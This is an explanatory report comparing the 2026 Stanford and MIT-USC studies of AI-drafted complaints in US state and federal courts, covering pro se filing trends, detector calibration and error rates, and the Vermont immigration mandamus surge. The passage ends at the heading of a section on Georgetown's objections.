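# AI-Drafted Lawsuits in US State and Federal Courts: The 2026 Stanford and MIT-USC Studies Compared

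## State courts, federal courts and what a study of AI drafting can measure

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of complaints from US federal courts, and it flagged 18 percent of those from early 2026. In November 2026, Stanford University researchers reported signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California, excluding debt-collection cases.

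A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit, and both teams wanted to know how often people now use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help write one. Anand Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California dated their paper 20 March 2026. The Stanford paper, *Detection Objection*, covers four state courts and comes from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). Stanford HAI announced it on 19 November 2026 in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, which gave the figure for Santa Clara. The same day, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED published *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, which gave the figure for both counties and specified that it excludes debt collection.

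Both teams inferred AI use from the text of complaints rather than observing it, so the meaning of their percentages depends on which courts the complaints came from and how the software classifies them.

### Complaints, dockets and people without lawyers

A complaint sets out what happened, what legal claim follows from it and what the plaintiff (the person suing) wants the court to order. In federal court, it must also explain why the case belongs there. Each case has a docket, a list in which every motion, response, order or hearing gets its own entry. The first docket entry is almost always the complaint, and Shah and Levy looked there for the documents they tested.

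PACER, the federal courts' paid record system, holds federal dockets. RECAP is a free public archive of PACER documents uploaded through a browser extension. The extension's users are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and legal researchers, according to Shah and Levy, so the archive is incomplete and underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers. No similar system covers all state courts, and the Stanford team collected its complaints from individual county courts.

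A person who takes part in a lawsuit without a lawyer is self-represented, or *pro se*. The right to do this in federal court dates to the Judiciary Act of 1789. Following the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Haines v. Kerner*, federal judges read pro se filings charitably and often overlook technical defects.

Either side can be pro se, but only the plaintiff chooses to sue and writes the complaint. The Los Angeles court project described in Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) is for tenants without lawyers, but in an eviction case the landlord files the complaint. A court can therefore have many unrepresented litigants and still receive few complaints written by them.

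### How state and federal courts differ

The country has 94 federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin, and about 16,000 state trial courts, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal and State Courts*. A civil case usually qualifies for federal court because the claim rests on federal law, or because the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Claims under federal law include civil rights violations and patent and trademark infringement, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *What types of cases are heard in the federal district courts?* State courts hear most other cases, including most contract and personal-injury cases, wills and estates, and family law, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*. For example, a landlord-tenant dispute in San Jose normally goes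 to the Santa Clara County court.

State courts hear over 90 percent of American cases, though many of these are traffic tickets. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) estimated about 66 million state cases a year from 2022 data, and according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*, traffic infractions made up about 46 percent of incoming cases in 2024. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Shah and Levy's numbers imply roughly 247,000 federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. That is about fifty state civil cases for every federal one, so the same percentage of AI-assisted complaints would mean far more documents in state courts.

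Much of the state civil docket is about money owed. Contract, small-claims, injury and real-property cases make up about 80 percent of civil filings in preliminary 2025 data from about 20 states and territories, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. Suits by sellers against buyers, a category that typically includes debt collection, grew from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in the states that report them. The Bay Area figure of "more than a third" excludes debt collection, so it does not apply to everything a county court receives.

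Suing in federal court is also harder than in state court. The filing fee is $405, about double the median state fee. A federal complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a judge may have to rule on that at the start. Most state courts accept "notice pleading", under which the complaint only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about. Shah and Levy reason that if AI is helping people without lawyers sue in federal court despite these hurdles, its effect in state courts is likely larger.

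That argument fits the typical state better than it fits the Bay Area. Shah and Levy themselves name California as one of the few large states with a fee comparable to the federal one, and California law requires plaintiffs to state the facts behind a claim, not just give notice of it. Simpler pleading rules could also support the opposite conclusion, because a chatbot has less drafting to take over where a plain description of the dispute is enough.

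### How a detector turns text into a percentage

An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a document, based on patterns in the wording. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal complaints, built a simple detector from three such patterns: how much sentence length varies (AI prose tends to be more even), how densely a complaint uses words typical of AI prose, and how varied its vocabulary is, measured as the ratio of different words to total words within a window that moves through the text. Commercial detectors such as Pangram, which Shah and Levy used, learn their patterns from training texts instead.

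Legal writing contains less evidence for an AI detector to use because its vocabulary is narrow and much of it is boilerplate, as Stanford HAI points out. The detector's training texts may also have included little law. Court forms reduce the evidence further because litigants who fill them in write less prose. *The New Pro Se* found a net rise in AI flags of 9.8 percent across its whole sample and 13.9 percent among complaints not written on a form.

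A detector gives each document a score and flags it as AI if the score is above a chosen threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold by running the detector on texts known to be human-written and seeing how many it flags. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI detection in long-form writing, used 80,000 human documents and set its threshold so that 1 percent of them were flagged. That 1 percent is the false positive rate, the share of human-written documents that a detector wrongly flags. Sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted documents that it correctly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both.

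Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints, of which 200 are AI-assisted. A strict detection threshold might correctly flag 70 percent of the AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. A loose threshold might correctly flag 90 percent and wrongly flag 10 percent.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted complaints flagged, of 200 | 140 | 180 |
| Human-written complaints flagged, of 800 | 8 | 80 |
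| Flagged share of all 1,000 | 14.8% | 26% |

The true share is 20 percent, and neither setting returns it. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back to it:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the strict threshold, the calculation is (14.8 − 1) ÷ (70 − 1), or 20 percent, and the loose threshold gives the same result. Correcting a detector's output with documents of known origin is a form of calibration. The flagged share is the percentage of documents the detector marks, and the estimated prevalence is the percentage after calibration. The federal 18 percent is a flagged share, while the Bay Area figure is an estimated prevalence. In Stanford's trial, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

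A detector's false positive rate is much easier to measure than its sensitivity. A complaint from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human work, so any flag on it can be counted as a mistake. Measuring sensitivity requires complaints known to be AI-assisted, and litigants rarely label them. Researchers can't simply use the sensitivity found in tests on other kinds of text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, found that Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of AI-written proofs when it received text extracted from a PDF, although it wrongly flagged just one human passage. That rate may not apply to complaints, but the result shows that a detector can almost never flag human writing and still miss most of the AI text in a specialized field. In that case, the share of complaints flagged is a lower bound on the share drafted with AI.

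Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of the federal study, gives further reasons for caution. It cites an experiment in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent, and other research that found lower accuracy on documents mixing human and machine writing. It also cites a Stanford finding that detectors disproportionately flag the work of non-native English speakers, which raises the count, while the other errors lower it. Such weaknesses make a detector a poor basis for accusing any one litigant. A percentage calculated over hundreds of complaints can still be useful if someone has measured the error rates on similar documents.

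### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

The pro se share is the percentage of civil cases in which a party has no lawyer. It comes from court records and does not by itself indicate AI use. Shah and Levy put it at 16.8 percent for the federal courts in fiscal year 2025. Their 18 percent figure is the share of sampled complaints that the detector flagged, whether or not a lawyer filed them. The two figures are close by coincidence, which makes them easy to confuse.

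Only the Stanford team measured the share of *self-represented* complaints with signs of AI, which reached 72 percent in Santa Clara County in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Shah and Levy did not attempt a federal equivalent because RECAP holds too few pro se documents.

| What the percentage counts | Who measured it | Most recent figure |
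|---|---|---|
| Civil cases in which a party has no lawyer | Shah and Levy | 16.8%, federal courts, fiscal year 2025 |
| All examined complaints with signs of AI | Shah and Levy | 18%, federal sample, early 2026 |
| All examined complaints with signs of AI | Stanford team, as reported by KQED | More than a third, Santa Clara and San Francisco, non-debt, 2026 |
| Self-represented complaints with signs of AI | Stanford team, as reported by Focal News | 72%, Santa Clara, 2026 |

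Georgetown Law mistakenly describes the federal sample of 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented litigants, and inserts words to that effect, in brackets, into a quotation from the paper. Shah and Levy sampled complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, and they think lawyers' complaints are overrepresented. Georgetown's reading implies that the detector flagged fewer than one in five complaints by people without lawyers, but the federal study contains no such finding.

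### What counts as a sign of AI

A flagged complaint may be one that a chatbot composed from a few typed sentences, or one that a litigant or lawyer wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish. Some detectors try to distinguish the two. Pangram 4, for example, reports what fractions of a text it classifies as AI-written, AI-assisted and human. Researchers must still decide how to count AI-assisted text. *IdeaLens* counts a text as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. *SnapJudge*, in one of its tests, counts every text that Pangram labels either AI or mixed. A complaint that is 30 percent AI-written, 30 percent AI-assisted and 40 percent human would score 0.45 and count as human under the *IdeaLens* rule, but would presumably be labeled mixed and count as AI in the *SnapJudge* test.

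The flag doesn't measure quality either, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who took no part in the study, told Focal News. Some uses of AI also leave nothing for a detector to find. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, noted that many self-represented litigants use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library. Someone who learned from a chatbot that they had a claim, then wrote the complaint alone, would count as a human author in both studies.

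## The federal study's case from filing counts

Much of Shah and Levy's paper is about court filing statistics, which AI use can affect even when it leaves no trace in a complaint's wording. This part of their argument doesn't depend on an AI detector. For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for a fairly steady share of federal civil cases. That share began rising soon after chatbots became widely available. Almost all the additional cases came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The rise was steepest in types of cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, and it happened in nearly every state. Each of these facts could have another cause, but Shah and Levy find the combination hard to explain unless generative AI played a part.

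### The records and the exclusions

The federal study covers more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026. A federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so ChatGPT came out two months into fiscal year 2023.

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, maintains a database that lists each case's court, filing date and subject, and which parties, if any, lacked a lawyer. Table C-13, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes every year, has only annual totals for each district. Shah and Levy took their headline figures from Table C-13 and their breakdowns by party and type of case from the database.

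The federal study excluded prisoners, who sue under different rules and for different reasons. Prisoners filed 48,183 petitions without a lawyer in fiscal year 2025, more than the 41,788 pro se cases filed by everyone else, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (Table C-13).

They also left out mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product and the courts send their cases to one judge. In Table C-13 they did so by dropping one district, Northern Florida. For fiscal year 2020, U.S. Courts listed 196,394 pro se filings there, 90 percent of the national total and more than 1,400 times the district's usual number. The likely source is suits by veterans over allegedly defective 3M earplugs. A judicial panel had assigned those suits to a Northern Florida judge in April 2019, according to TRAC's *COVID-19 Has Not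 Stemmed Flow of New Federal Civil Litigation*, and new ones rose from 118 in December 2019 to 7,557 in January 2020.

| Fiscal year | Pro se filings, all districts | Northern Florida | Remainder | Pro se share of remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 217,672 | 196,394 | 21,278 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 31,515 | 9,193 | 22,322 | 11.6% |
| 2023 | 39,408 | 12,038 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 54,675 | 23,197 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
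| 2025 | 41,788 | 298 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Subtracting Northern Florida reproduces Shah and Levy's counts for 2023 to 2025 exactly. With the district included, the pro se share would have been 53 percent in 2020, and pro se filings would have fallen by 24 percent between 2024 and 2025 instead of rising by 32 percent. The exclusion still seems right, because filings from one organized litigation are weak evidence of how many people decide on their own to sue. The earplug cases continued to affect national totals years later, and Congressional Research Service (2025) attributed part of a 26 percent drop in civil filings from 2023 to 2024 to a decline in earplug suits.

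### A flat share, then a steep rise

The argument starts from how little the pro se share used to change. Mark Gough and Emily Taylor Poppe found in *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020) that about 11 percent of non-prisoner federal civil cases from 1999 to 2018 were pro se. Shah and Levy's series stays near 11 percent from 2005 to 2022, though Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a rise from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012.

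The counts show the same pattern as the shares, but the increase starts earlier. Pro se filings averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2025 count is 79 percent above the 2005–2022 average.

The pro se share of cases stayed flat in 2023, even though the number of pro se cases rose 23 percent that year, because lawyers also filed many more cases. Outside Northern Florida, lawyers' filings rose from about 170,000 in 2022 to about 213,500 in 2023, according to U.S. Courts. New Jersey, Southern Florida and Northern Illinois accounted for four-fifths of that increase. Jumps that large in so few places usually come from mass litigation, which Shah and Levy removed from Table C-13 only for Northern Florida. If lawyers' filings had stayed at their 2022 level, the pro se share in 2023 would have been about 13.9 percent.

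The rise in pro se filings therefore seems to have started in 2023. This weakens the case that AI drafting caused it, because Shah and Levy's detector flagged only 1 percent of the complaints they sampled from that year. Both findings can be right, since the sample underrepresents people without lawyers, but the evidence linking the extra cases to AI is weakest for the first 5,000 or so.

Shah and Levy also calculate how much of the overall growth in litigation came from people without lawyers. Federal courts received about 31,170 more cases in 2025 than in an average year before AI, and 18,280 of these, or 59 percent, were pro se. Lawyers filed unusually few cases in 2022, so measuring from that year raises the total growth to about 55,000 cases and lowers the pro se share to 35 percent. On either baseline, pro se filings grew much faster than lawyers' filings, which in 2025 were about 7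 percent above their long-run average.

The Federal Judicial Center's database gives higher pro se shares, 14.1 percent in 2022 and 19.9 percent in 2025. Shah and Levy could remove mass litigation from every district in that database, which leaves a smaller total against which to measure the pro se share. The increase is about five or six percentage points in both sources.

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, uses the same database and finds the same shift. It counts only cases with a pro se *plaintiff* and compares their share of all filings from fiscal year 2008 up to ChatGPT's release with their share afterward. The share rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. These figures are close to Shah and Levy's 11 and 16.8 percent, but they are averages over long periods. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, the share had reached 22.3 percent.

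Cohen-Sasson also tested how the share changed over time. It grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterward, with no statistically clear jump at the release. By the end of the data, the share was about eight points above the old trend. A gradual rise would be expected if people adopted the tools over time, but many other social and economic changes are gradual too. In the last four quarters before ChatGPT, the share was already 13.06 percent, well above its average for the whole earlier period.

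Cohen-Sasson checked whether the increase merely reflects a different mix of courts and subjects. After adjusting for both, he found that the odds of a case having a pro se plaintiff were 36 percent higher than before ChatGPT. The unadjusted shares imply odds about 60 percent higher, so the changing mix explains some of the rise, but not most of it. AI could have contributed even to the part explained by the mix, if it led more people to file the kinds of suit that people often bring without a lawyer.

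### The extra cases come from plaintiffs

The pro se totals include both people who chose to sue and people who were sued, so Shah and Levy separated the two. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896, and cases with no lawyer on either side rose from 775 to 1,081. Almost all of the increase therefore came from people who chose to sue, which counts against one simple economic explanation, that more people are being sued over debts and can't afford a lawyer.

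The new plaintiffs may be people who would otherwise not have sued, or people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. If many had switched away from lawyers, one might expect lawyers' filings to have fallen, but they didn't. Shah and Levy point out that this isn't conclusive, because new clients could have replaced the ones who left. Cohen-Sasson's figures are similar. Between the two periods, average quarterly filings by pro se plaintiffs rose by 55 percent, while filings by represented plaintiffs fell by 3 percent. In civil rights cases, both rose.

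Pro se defense became slightly less common, even though an individual defendant can use the same chatbot as a plaintiff and save the same legal fees. This suggests that either few people are dropping their lawyers because of AI, or AI is more useful for starting a case than for answering one. The comparison is rough, since many defendants are companies or government bodies that can't represent themselves.

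### How cheaper drafting could lead to more lawsuits

Shah and Levy use a small economic model to explain why AI should affect some kinds of case more than others. It treats legal work as something a person can either buy or make at home. A potential plaintiff has three options:

- Do nothing, which is worth zero.
- Hire a lawyer, which is worth the expected result of the case with a lawyer minus the lawyer's price, *p*.
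- Sue alone, which is worth the expected result without a lawyer minus the cost of the person's own time and effort.

The person takes whichever option is worth most. Hiring a lawyer beats suing alone when the lawyer's price is no higher than what the lawyer is worth to that person, *V*:

*V* = (expected result with a lawyer − expected result alone) + cost of the person's own effort

AI reduces *V* in two ways. Drafting takes less effort, and the same effort may produce a better complaint. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer would charge each of two people $5,000, and AI cuts the cost of doing the work alone from $2,500 to $1,000.

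| | Larger claim | Smaller claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a lawyer | $12,000 − $5,000 = $7,000 | $4,000 − $5,000 = −$1,000 |
| Sue alone, before AI | $9,000 − $2,500 = $6,500 | $2,000 − $2,500 = −$500 |
| Sue alone, with AI | $9,000 − $1,000 = $8,000 | $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 |

The person with the larger claim now sues without a lawyer instead of hiring one, and the person with the smaller claim now files a suit that would not otherwise have been filed. Together they add two pro se cases to the statistics but only one lawsuit to the total, because the person with the larger claim would have sued anyway.

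Real cases can be hard to classify. Nan Zhong, a Google engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. None took the cases, so AI didn't replace a lawyer when Zhong and his son used it to draft the complaints. It is unknown whether they would have sued without AI.

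The model then moves from individuals to types of case. People who bring the same type of case differ in how much a lawyer is worth to them. Before AI, the pro se share is the fraction for whom *V* is below the price, written *F*(*p*), where *F* gives the fraction of plaintiffs whose *V* falls below any chosen amount. If AI lowers everyone's *V* by an amount *a*, the share becomes *F*(*p* + *a*), and the increase is approximately

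change in pro se share ≈ *a* × *f*(*p*)

where *f*(*p*) measures how thickly people cluster around the point of indifference. AI has a large effect where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer, and little effect where nearly everyone strongly preferred one.

Strictly, this formula describes people who switch from hiring a lawyer, because it holds the group of plaintiffs fixed, and anyone in that group whose *V* was just above the price had been hiring one. The filing counts suggest new plaintiffs more than switching. Shah and Levy say their model allows for both. They also mention that people may learn from a chatbot about a claim they didn't know they had, which the formula doesn't separate out. They expect AI to help lawyers too, but less, because lawyers could already write adequate complaints.

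### Simple and complex cases

To test the prediction, Shah and Levy needed to know which types of case had many people near the point of indifference, so they used each type's pro se share before AI as a stand-in. They ranked the federal courts' 86 types of non-prisoner civil case by that share and split the list so that about half of all cases fell on each side. They called the 48 types with higher shares "simple" and the 38 with lower shares "complex".

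| Type of case | Pro se share before AI | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Other civil rights | 50.7% | Simple |
| Foreclosure | 30.5% | Simple |
| Employment discrimination | 18.0% | Simple |
| Consumer credit | 9.2% | Simple |
| Naturalization applications | 9.0% | Complex |
| Insurance | 4.8% | Complex |
| Product liability | 4.1% | Complex |
| Patent | 2.6% | Complex |

Shah and Levy acknowledge that the labels describe how often people went without a lawyer, not how hard the law is. Racketeering and antitrust suits count as simple, while reviews of Social Security disability decisions count as complex. Consumer credit, one of the paper's main examples of a case that suits AI, is only just above the cutoff.

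Still, the groups differ in ways that fit the theory. Case types for which the courts publish fill-in complaint forms make up 63 percent of the simple group and none of the complex group. About 30 percent of complex cases ask a judge to review a decision by an agency or another court, compared with 6 percent of simple ones. A person seeking review has to find a legal error in an existing record rather than describe what happened. Patent and securities suits, which have special filing rules, are also mostly in the complex group.

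After 2022 the pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. In the appendix version of the chart, the simple group ends at about 31 percent and the complex group at about 7 percent. Shah and Levy tried several other cutoffs between the two groups and found a similar separation each time.

This is weaker evidence for AI than it appears. The way the groups were defined guarantees a gap between them, so only the change after 2022 counts, but almost any nationwide push toward self-representation would change the simple group more. Suppose the value of a lawyer follows a bell curve in two types of case, and something lowers it by 0.3 standard deviations in both. A type that started at 30 percent pro se would rise to about 41 percent, and one that started at 5 percent would rise to about 9. The cause could be chatbots, but it could just as well be a fall in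 incomes that makes lawyers harder to afford.

The contrast between simple and complex cases also looks starker in percentage points than in growth rates. Shah and Levy report docket entries per case and per court for each group in the 54 districts with full data, and dividing the per-court figure by the per-case figure gives a rough count of cases per court. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases per court had grown by nearly 90 percent in the simple group and about 80 percent in the complex group. Self-represented people still brought only a small share of the complex cases because their share had been small to begin with.

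*The New Pro Se* also reports mixed results. The pro se share of civil rights cases rose by 7.4 points, from 28.2 to 35.6 percent. The share in "other statutory" cases, a grouping of suits under assorted federal laws, rose by 8.3 points from a lower base of 11.2 percent. A high earlier share therefore isn't the only factor in where the growth happened.

The simple group also includes habeas corpus petitions by immigration detainees asking a court to review their detention, a type of case with an obvious connection to government policy. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit and District* classes these as prisoner petitions and lists 2,305 of them in fiscal year 2025 among cases involving the federal government. The headline figure of 16.8 percent, from Table C-13, therefore probably excludes them, while the figures for simple cases may include them.

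### Nearly every state, and the exception of Vermont

If a local change had caused the rise, such as a new help desk at one courthouse or a more favorable rule in one district, the extra cases should cluster in a few places. Shah and Levy compared each state's pro se filings in 2025 with its highest annual total from 2005 to 2022. All but six states exceeded their old record, and 14 of 94 districts fell short of theirs.

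Beating a record is a demanding test because the record year may have been unusual. About four in ten districts had set their previous records between 2009 and 2013, in the aftermath of the financial crisis. In 2025, Central California's count was 24 percent above its 2011 peak, Northern Illinois's was 63 percent above its 2012 peak, and the District of Columbia's was more than double its 2018 peak. Only national changes can explain a pattern this broad, and AI is just one of those that occurred after 2022.

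Vermont is far outside the range of the other districts. Its federal court received 52 pro se filings from people other than prisoners in 2022 and 305 in 2023. The number rose to 1,122 in 2024, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025), then fell to 1,019 in 2025. More than four in five non-prisoner civil cases in the district now involve someone without a lawyer.

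Nearly all of the increase comes from one kind of immigration case. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles green cards and naturalization, had left some applications undecided for two years or more. An applicant can ask a federal court for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a duty, in this case deciding the application. Vermont's court is small and moves quickly, and the rules on where to sue were loose enough for applicants to sue the agency's director there.

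From 2023, online groups of applicants shared instructions for filing these suits in Vermont without a lawyer and recommended using AI. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit post from December 2024 whose author had Microsoft Copilot write the petition, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it. Some of the plaintiffs had no obvious tie to Vermont. PacerMonitor (2025), a docket-tracking service, lists a pro se suit against the USCIS director from May 2025 by a plaintiff with an address in Dover, Delaware. A different plaintiff with the same Dover suite number had filed a similar suit in Vermont less than three weeks earlier. That suggests a mail service or some shared help with filing, though the docket doesn't show which.

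Vermont is the paper's most direct evidence of people using AI to sue without a lawyer, but other factors also contributed to the surge there. Applicants sued because the agency was slow, chose Vermont because its court was fast, and learned what to do from other applicants. AI was equally available in New Hampshire, where pro se filings rose from 71 to 127 over the same three years. Immigration mandamus suits were also increasing before ChatGPT existed. TRAC, which compiles federal records, counted 4,347 nationwide in fiscal year 2021 and projected 6,276 for 2022. These suits also belong to the complex group, where the model predicts that AI should matter least.

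Vermont has little effect on the national totals over the whole period. It accounts for about 5 percent of the growth in pro se filings from 2022 to 2025, and excluding it lowers the 2024 pro se share in the database from 17.1 to 16.6 percent. However, this small district contributed a fifth of the national increase from 2023 to 2024. In 2025, Vermont's count fell slightly while the rest of the country added about 10,000 cases, so Vermont cannot explain the largest jump in the series.

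### What Shah and Levy claim about cause

Cause is hard to establish because everyone in the country got access to chatbots at the same time. Researchers can't compare courts where people had AI with courts where they didn't, and Shah and Levy have no records of who used it. They can only compare each court with its own past. Their case therefore depends on how stable that past was, and on the judgment that a break after so many stable years is unlikely to be the old trend continuing.

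Shah told Law360 Pulse that the results were "overwhelmingly only really consistent with" some large technological shift. Shah and Levy are more careful in the paper, which they call "necessarily descriptive". They do not claim to identify a causal effect of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, on pro se filing. They claim only that the filing record is hard to make sense of without generative AI playing a role.

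## The federal study's test of 1,600 complaints for AI text

Shah and Levy acknowledge that the rise in filings could also reflect a demographic shift, a change in legal-aid funding or some cultural change that nobody has considered. To narrow the possibilities, they looked for AI-generated text in the complaints. They ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 36 of the 200 from early 2026.

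### From docket to detector

Every complaint came from RECAP, the public archive of uploaded PACER documents. Shah and Levy followed the same steps for each one:

1. Choose a random day of the year, then a random civil case from that day.
2. Take the first document under the first docket entry.
3. Discard it unless its description contains "complaint" or "petition", the case is not a prisoner's, and the PDF has at least 500 characters of text.
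4. Remove the header that PACER adds automatically (court name, filing date and case caption) and send the rest to Pangram.

The sample was random, but only among documents that someone had uploaded to RECAP. Shah and Levy report that the filter for prisoners' cases excluded no documents. Yet in fiscal year 2025, prisoners without lawyers filed about one federal civil case for every five filed by everyone else, so 1,600 random civil cases should have included a couple of hundred of theirs. Unless an earlier step had already removed them, RECAP seems to hold very few complaints by prisoners, and perhaps few by anyone who sues without a lawyer. The 500-character minimum may have excluded more of these complaints, since a scanned handwritten complaint can contain little machine-readable text.

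### What counts as a hit

Shah and Levy counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

Pangram divides a long document into segments, scores each one, and then produces an overall score and label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which used version 2. Researchers can use the segments to estimate how much of a document is AI text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), for example, classed a book as having "light" AI text if Pangram flagged up to a quarter of its segments, and "substantial" AI text if it flagged more.

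Shah and Levy's rule doesn't separate complaints by how much AI text they contain. A forty-page complaint with one AI-written passage could count as a hit, just like one written entirely by a chatbot. The 18 percent is the share of complaints in which Pangram detected any sign of AI text.

### The results and their margin of error

| Year of filing | Hits | Flagged share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
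| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

With only 200 complaints a year, chance alone can move a result by several percentage points. The last column shows this uncertainty as a Wilson interval, the method Shah and Levy use in their chart. If researchers drew many such samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true flagged share. For a flagged share *p* in a sample of *n* complaints, the interval is

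(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 36 hits in 200, *p* is 0.18 and the formula becomes

(0.1896 ± 0.0541) ÷ 1.0192

which gives 13.3 to 23.9 percent, or roughly one complaint in eight to one in four. Shah and Levy's own summary, "roughly one in five", falls inside that range, though their abstract overstates the result slightly with "more than 18%". The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for the detector's mistakes or for which documents people upload to RECAP.

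The upward trend is more certain than any single year's figure. The two hits from 2023 could both be mistakes. If three false hits fell at random among the 1,000 complaints from 2019 to 2023, two or more would land in 2023 about 10 percent of the time. The later increases are harder to attribute to chance. If the underlying share had stayed the same between 2025 and early 2026, a gap at least as wide as the observed 21 hits versus 36 would occur only about 3 percent of the time.

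The paper is dated 20 March, so its 2026 complaints come from less than three months. The 2025 complaints are only about seven months older on average, so the share was rising fast when the data ended. Shah and Levy do not seem to have published a revised version since, and Law360 Pulse was still quoting the March figures in August. The current federal share could be well above 18 percent.

### A figure for all plaintiffs

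Shah and Levy sampled complaints from plaintiffs with and without lawyers, but several accounts, including Georgetown Law's, have mistakenly presented the 18 percent as the rate among people without lawyers. Gizmodo's *Random People Armed with AI and No Lawyer* reported that "18 percent of pro se filings" now contain AI-generated text. It also applied the figure to the whole period since AI tools became widely available, but the share across all the complaints from 2023 to 2026 was 8.2 percent.

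Law360 Pulse introduces the results as evidence that a growing percentage of pro se filings show signs of AI, but then correctly describes the sample as random federal civil complaints. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* correctly reports the 18 percent as a share of federal complaints in general.

Some of the 36 flagged complaints almost certainly came from lawyers. By late 2025, people without lawyers were bringing a little over a fifth of federal civil cases, and RECAP underrepresents their complaints. If none of the 36 had come from lawyers, Pangram would have had to flag nearly every complaint by a self-represented plaintiff in the sample.

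### Why Shah and Levy call it a lower bound

Shah and Levy argue that the share of federal complaints with AI text is probably higher than their sample indicates. RECAP holds too few complaints by people without lawyers, and if those people use AI more than lawyers do, adding the missing complaints would raise the overall share.

To see how much this could matter, suppose people without lawyers wrote 5 percent of the sampled complaints but 20 percent of all federal complaints. The table shows two ways to get the same 18 percent in the sample.

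| | Self-represented people use AI more | Lawyers use AI more |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, self-represented | 50% | 10% |
| Flagged share, lawyers | 16.3% | 18.4% |
| Flagged share in the sample | 18% | 18% |
| Flagged share of all federal complaints | 23% | 17% |

The 18 percent is a lower bound only in the first case. Shah and Levy don't break down the test's hits by type of plaintiff, so their data don't show which case applies. The first is more plausible given the Stanford team's finding that signs of AI were far more common in self-represented complaints in Santa Clara County than in complaints overall.

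Shah and Levy also considered whether the archive might hold too *many* recent complaints by self-represented people. The only cause they could imagine was chatbots encouraging users to upload their complaints or install the RECAP extension. They tried several popular AI tools and couldn't get any of them to suggest either.

That test does not rule out another bias. Journalists and legal researchers are among the extension's main users, and they may be more interested in complaints that look AI-written. If so, self-represented complaints in RECAP would contain AI text more often than those outside it, which would raise the flagged share. The effect is probably limited because the archive consists mostly of lawyers' documents.

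### Georgetown's objections to the detector

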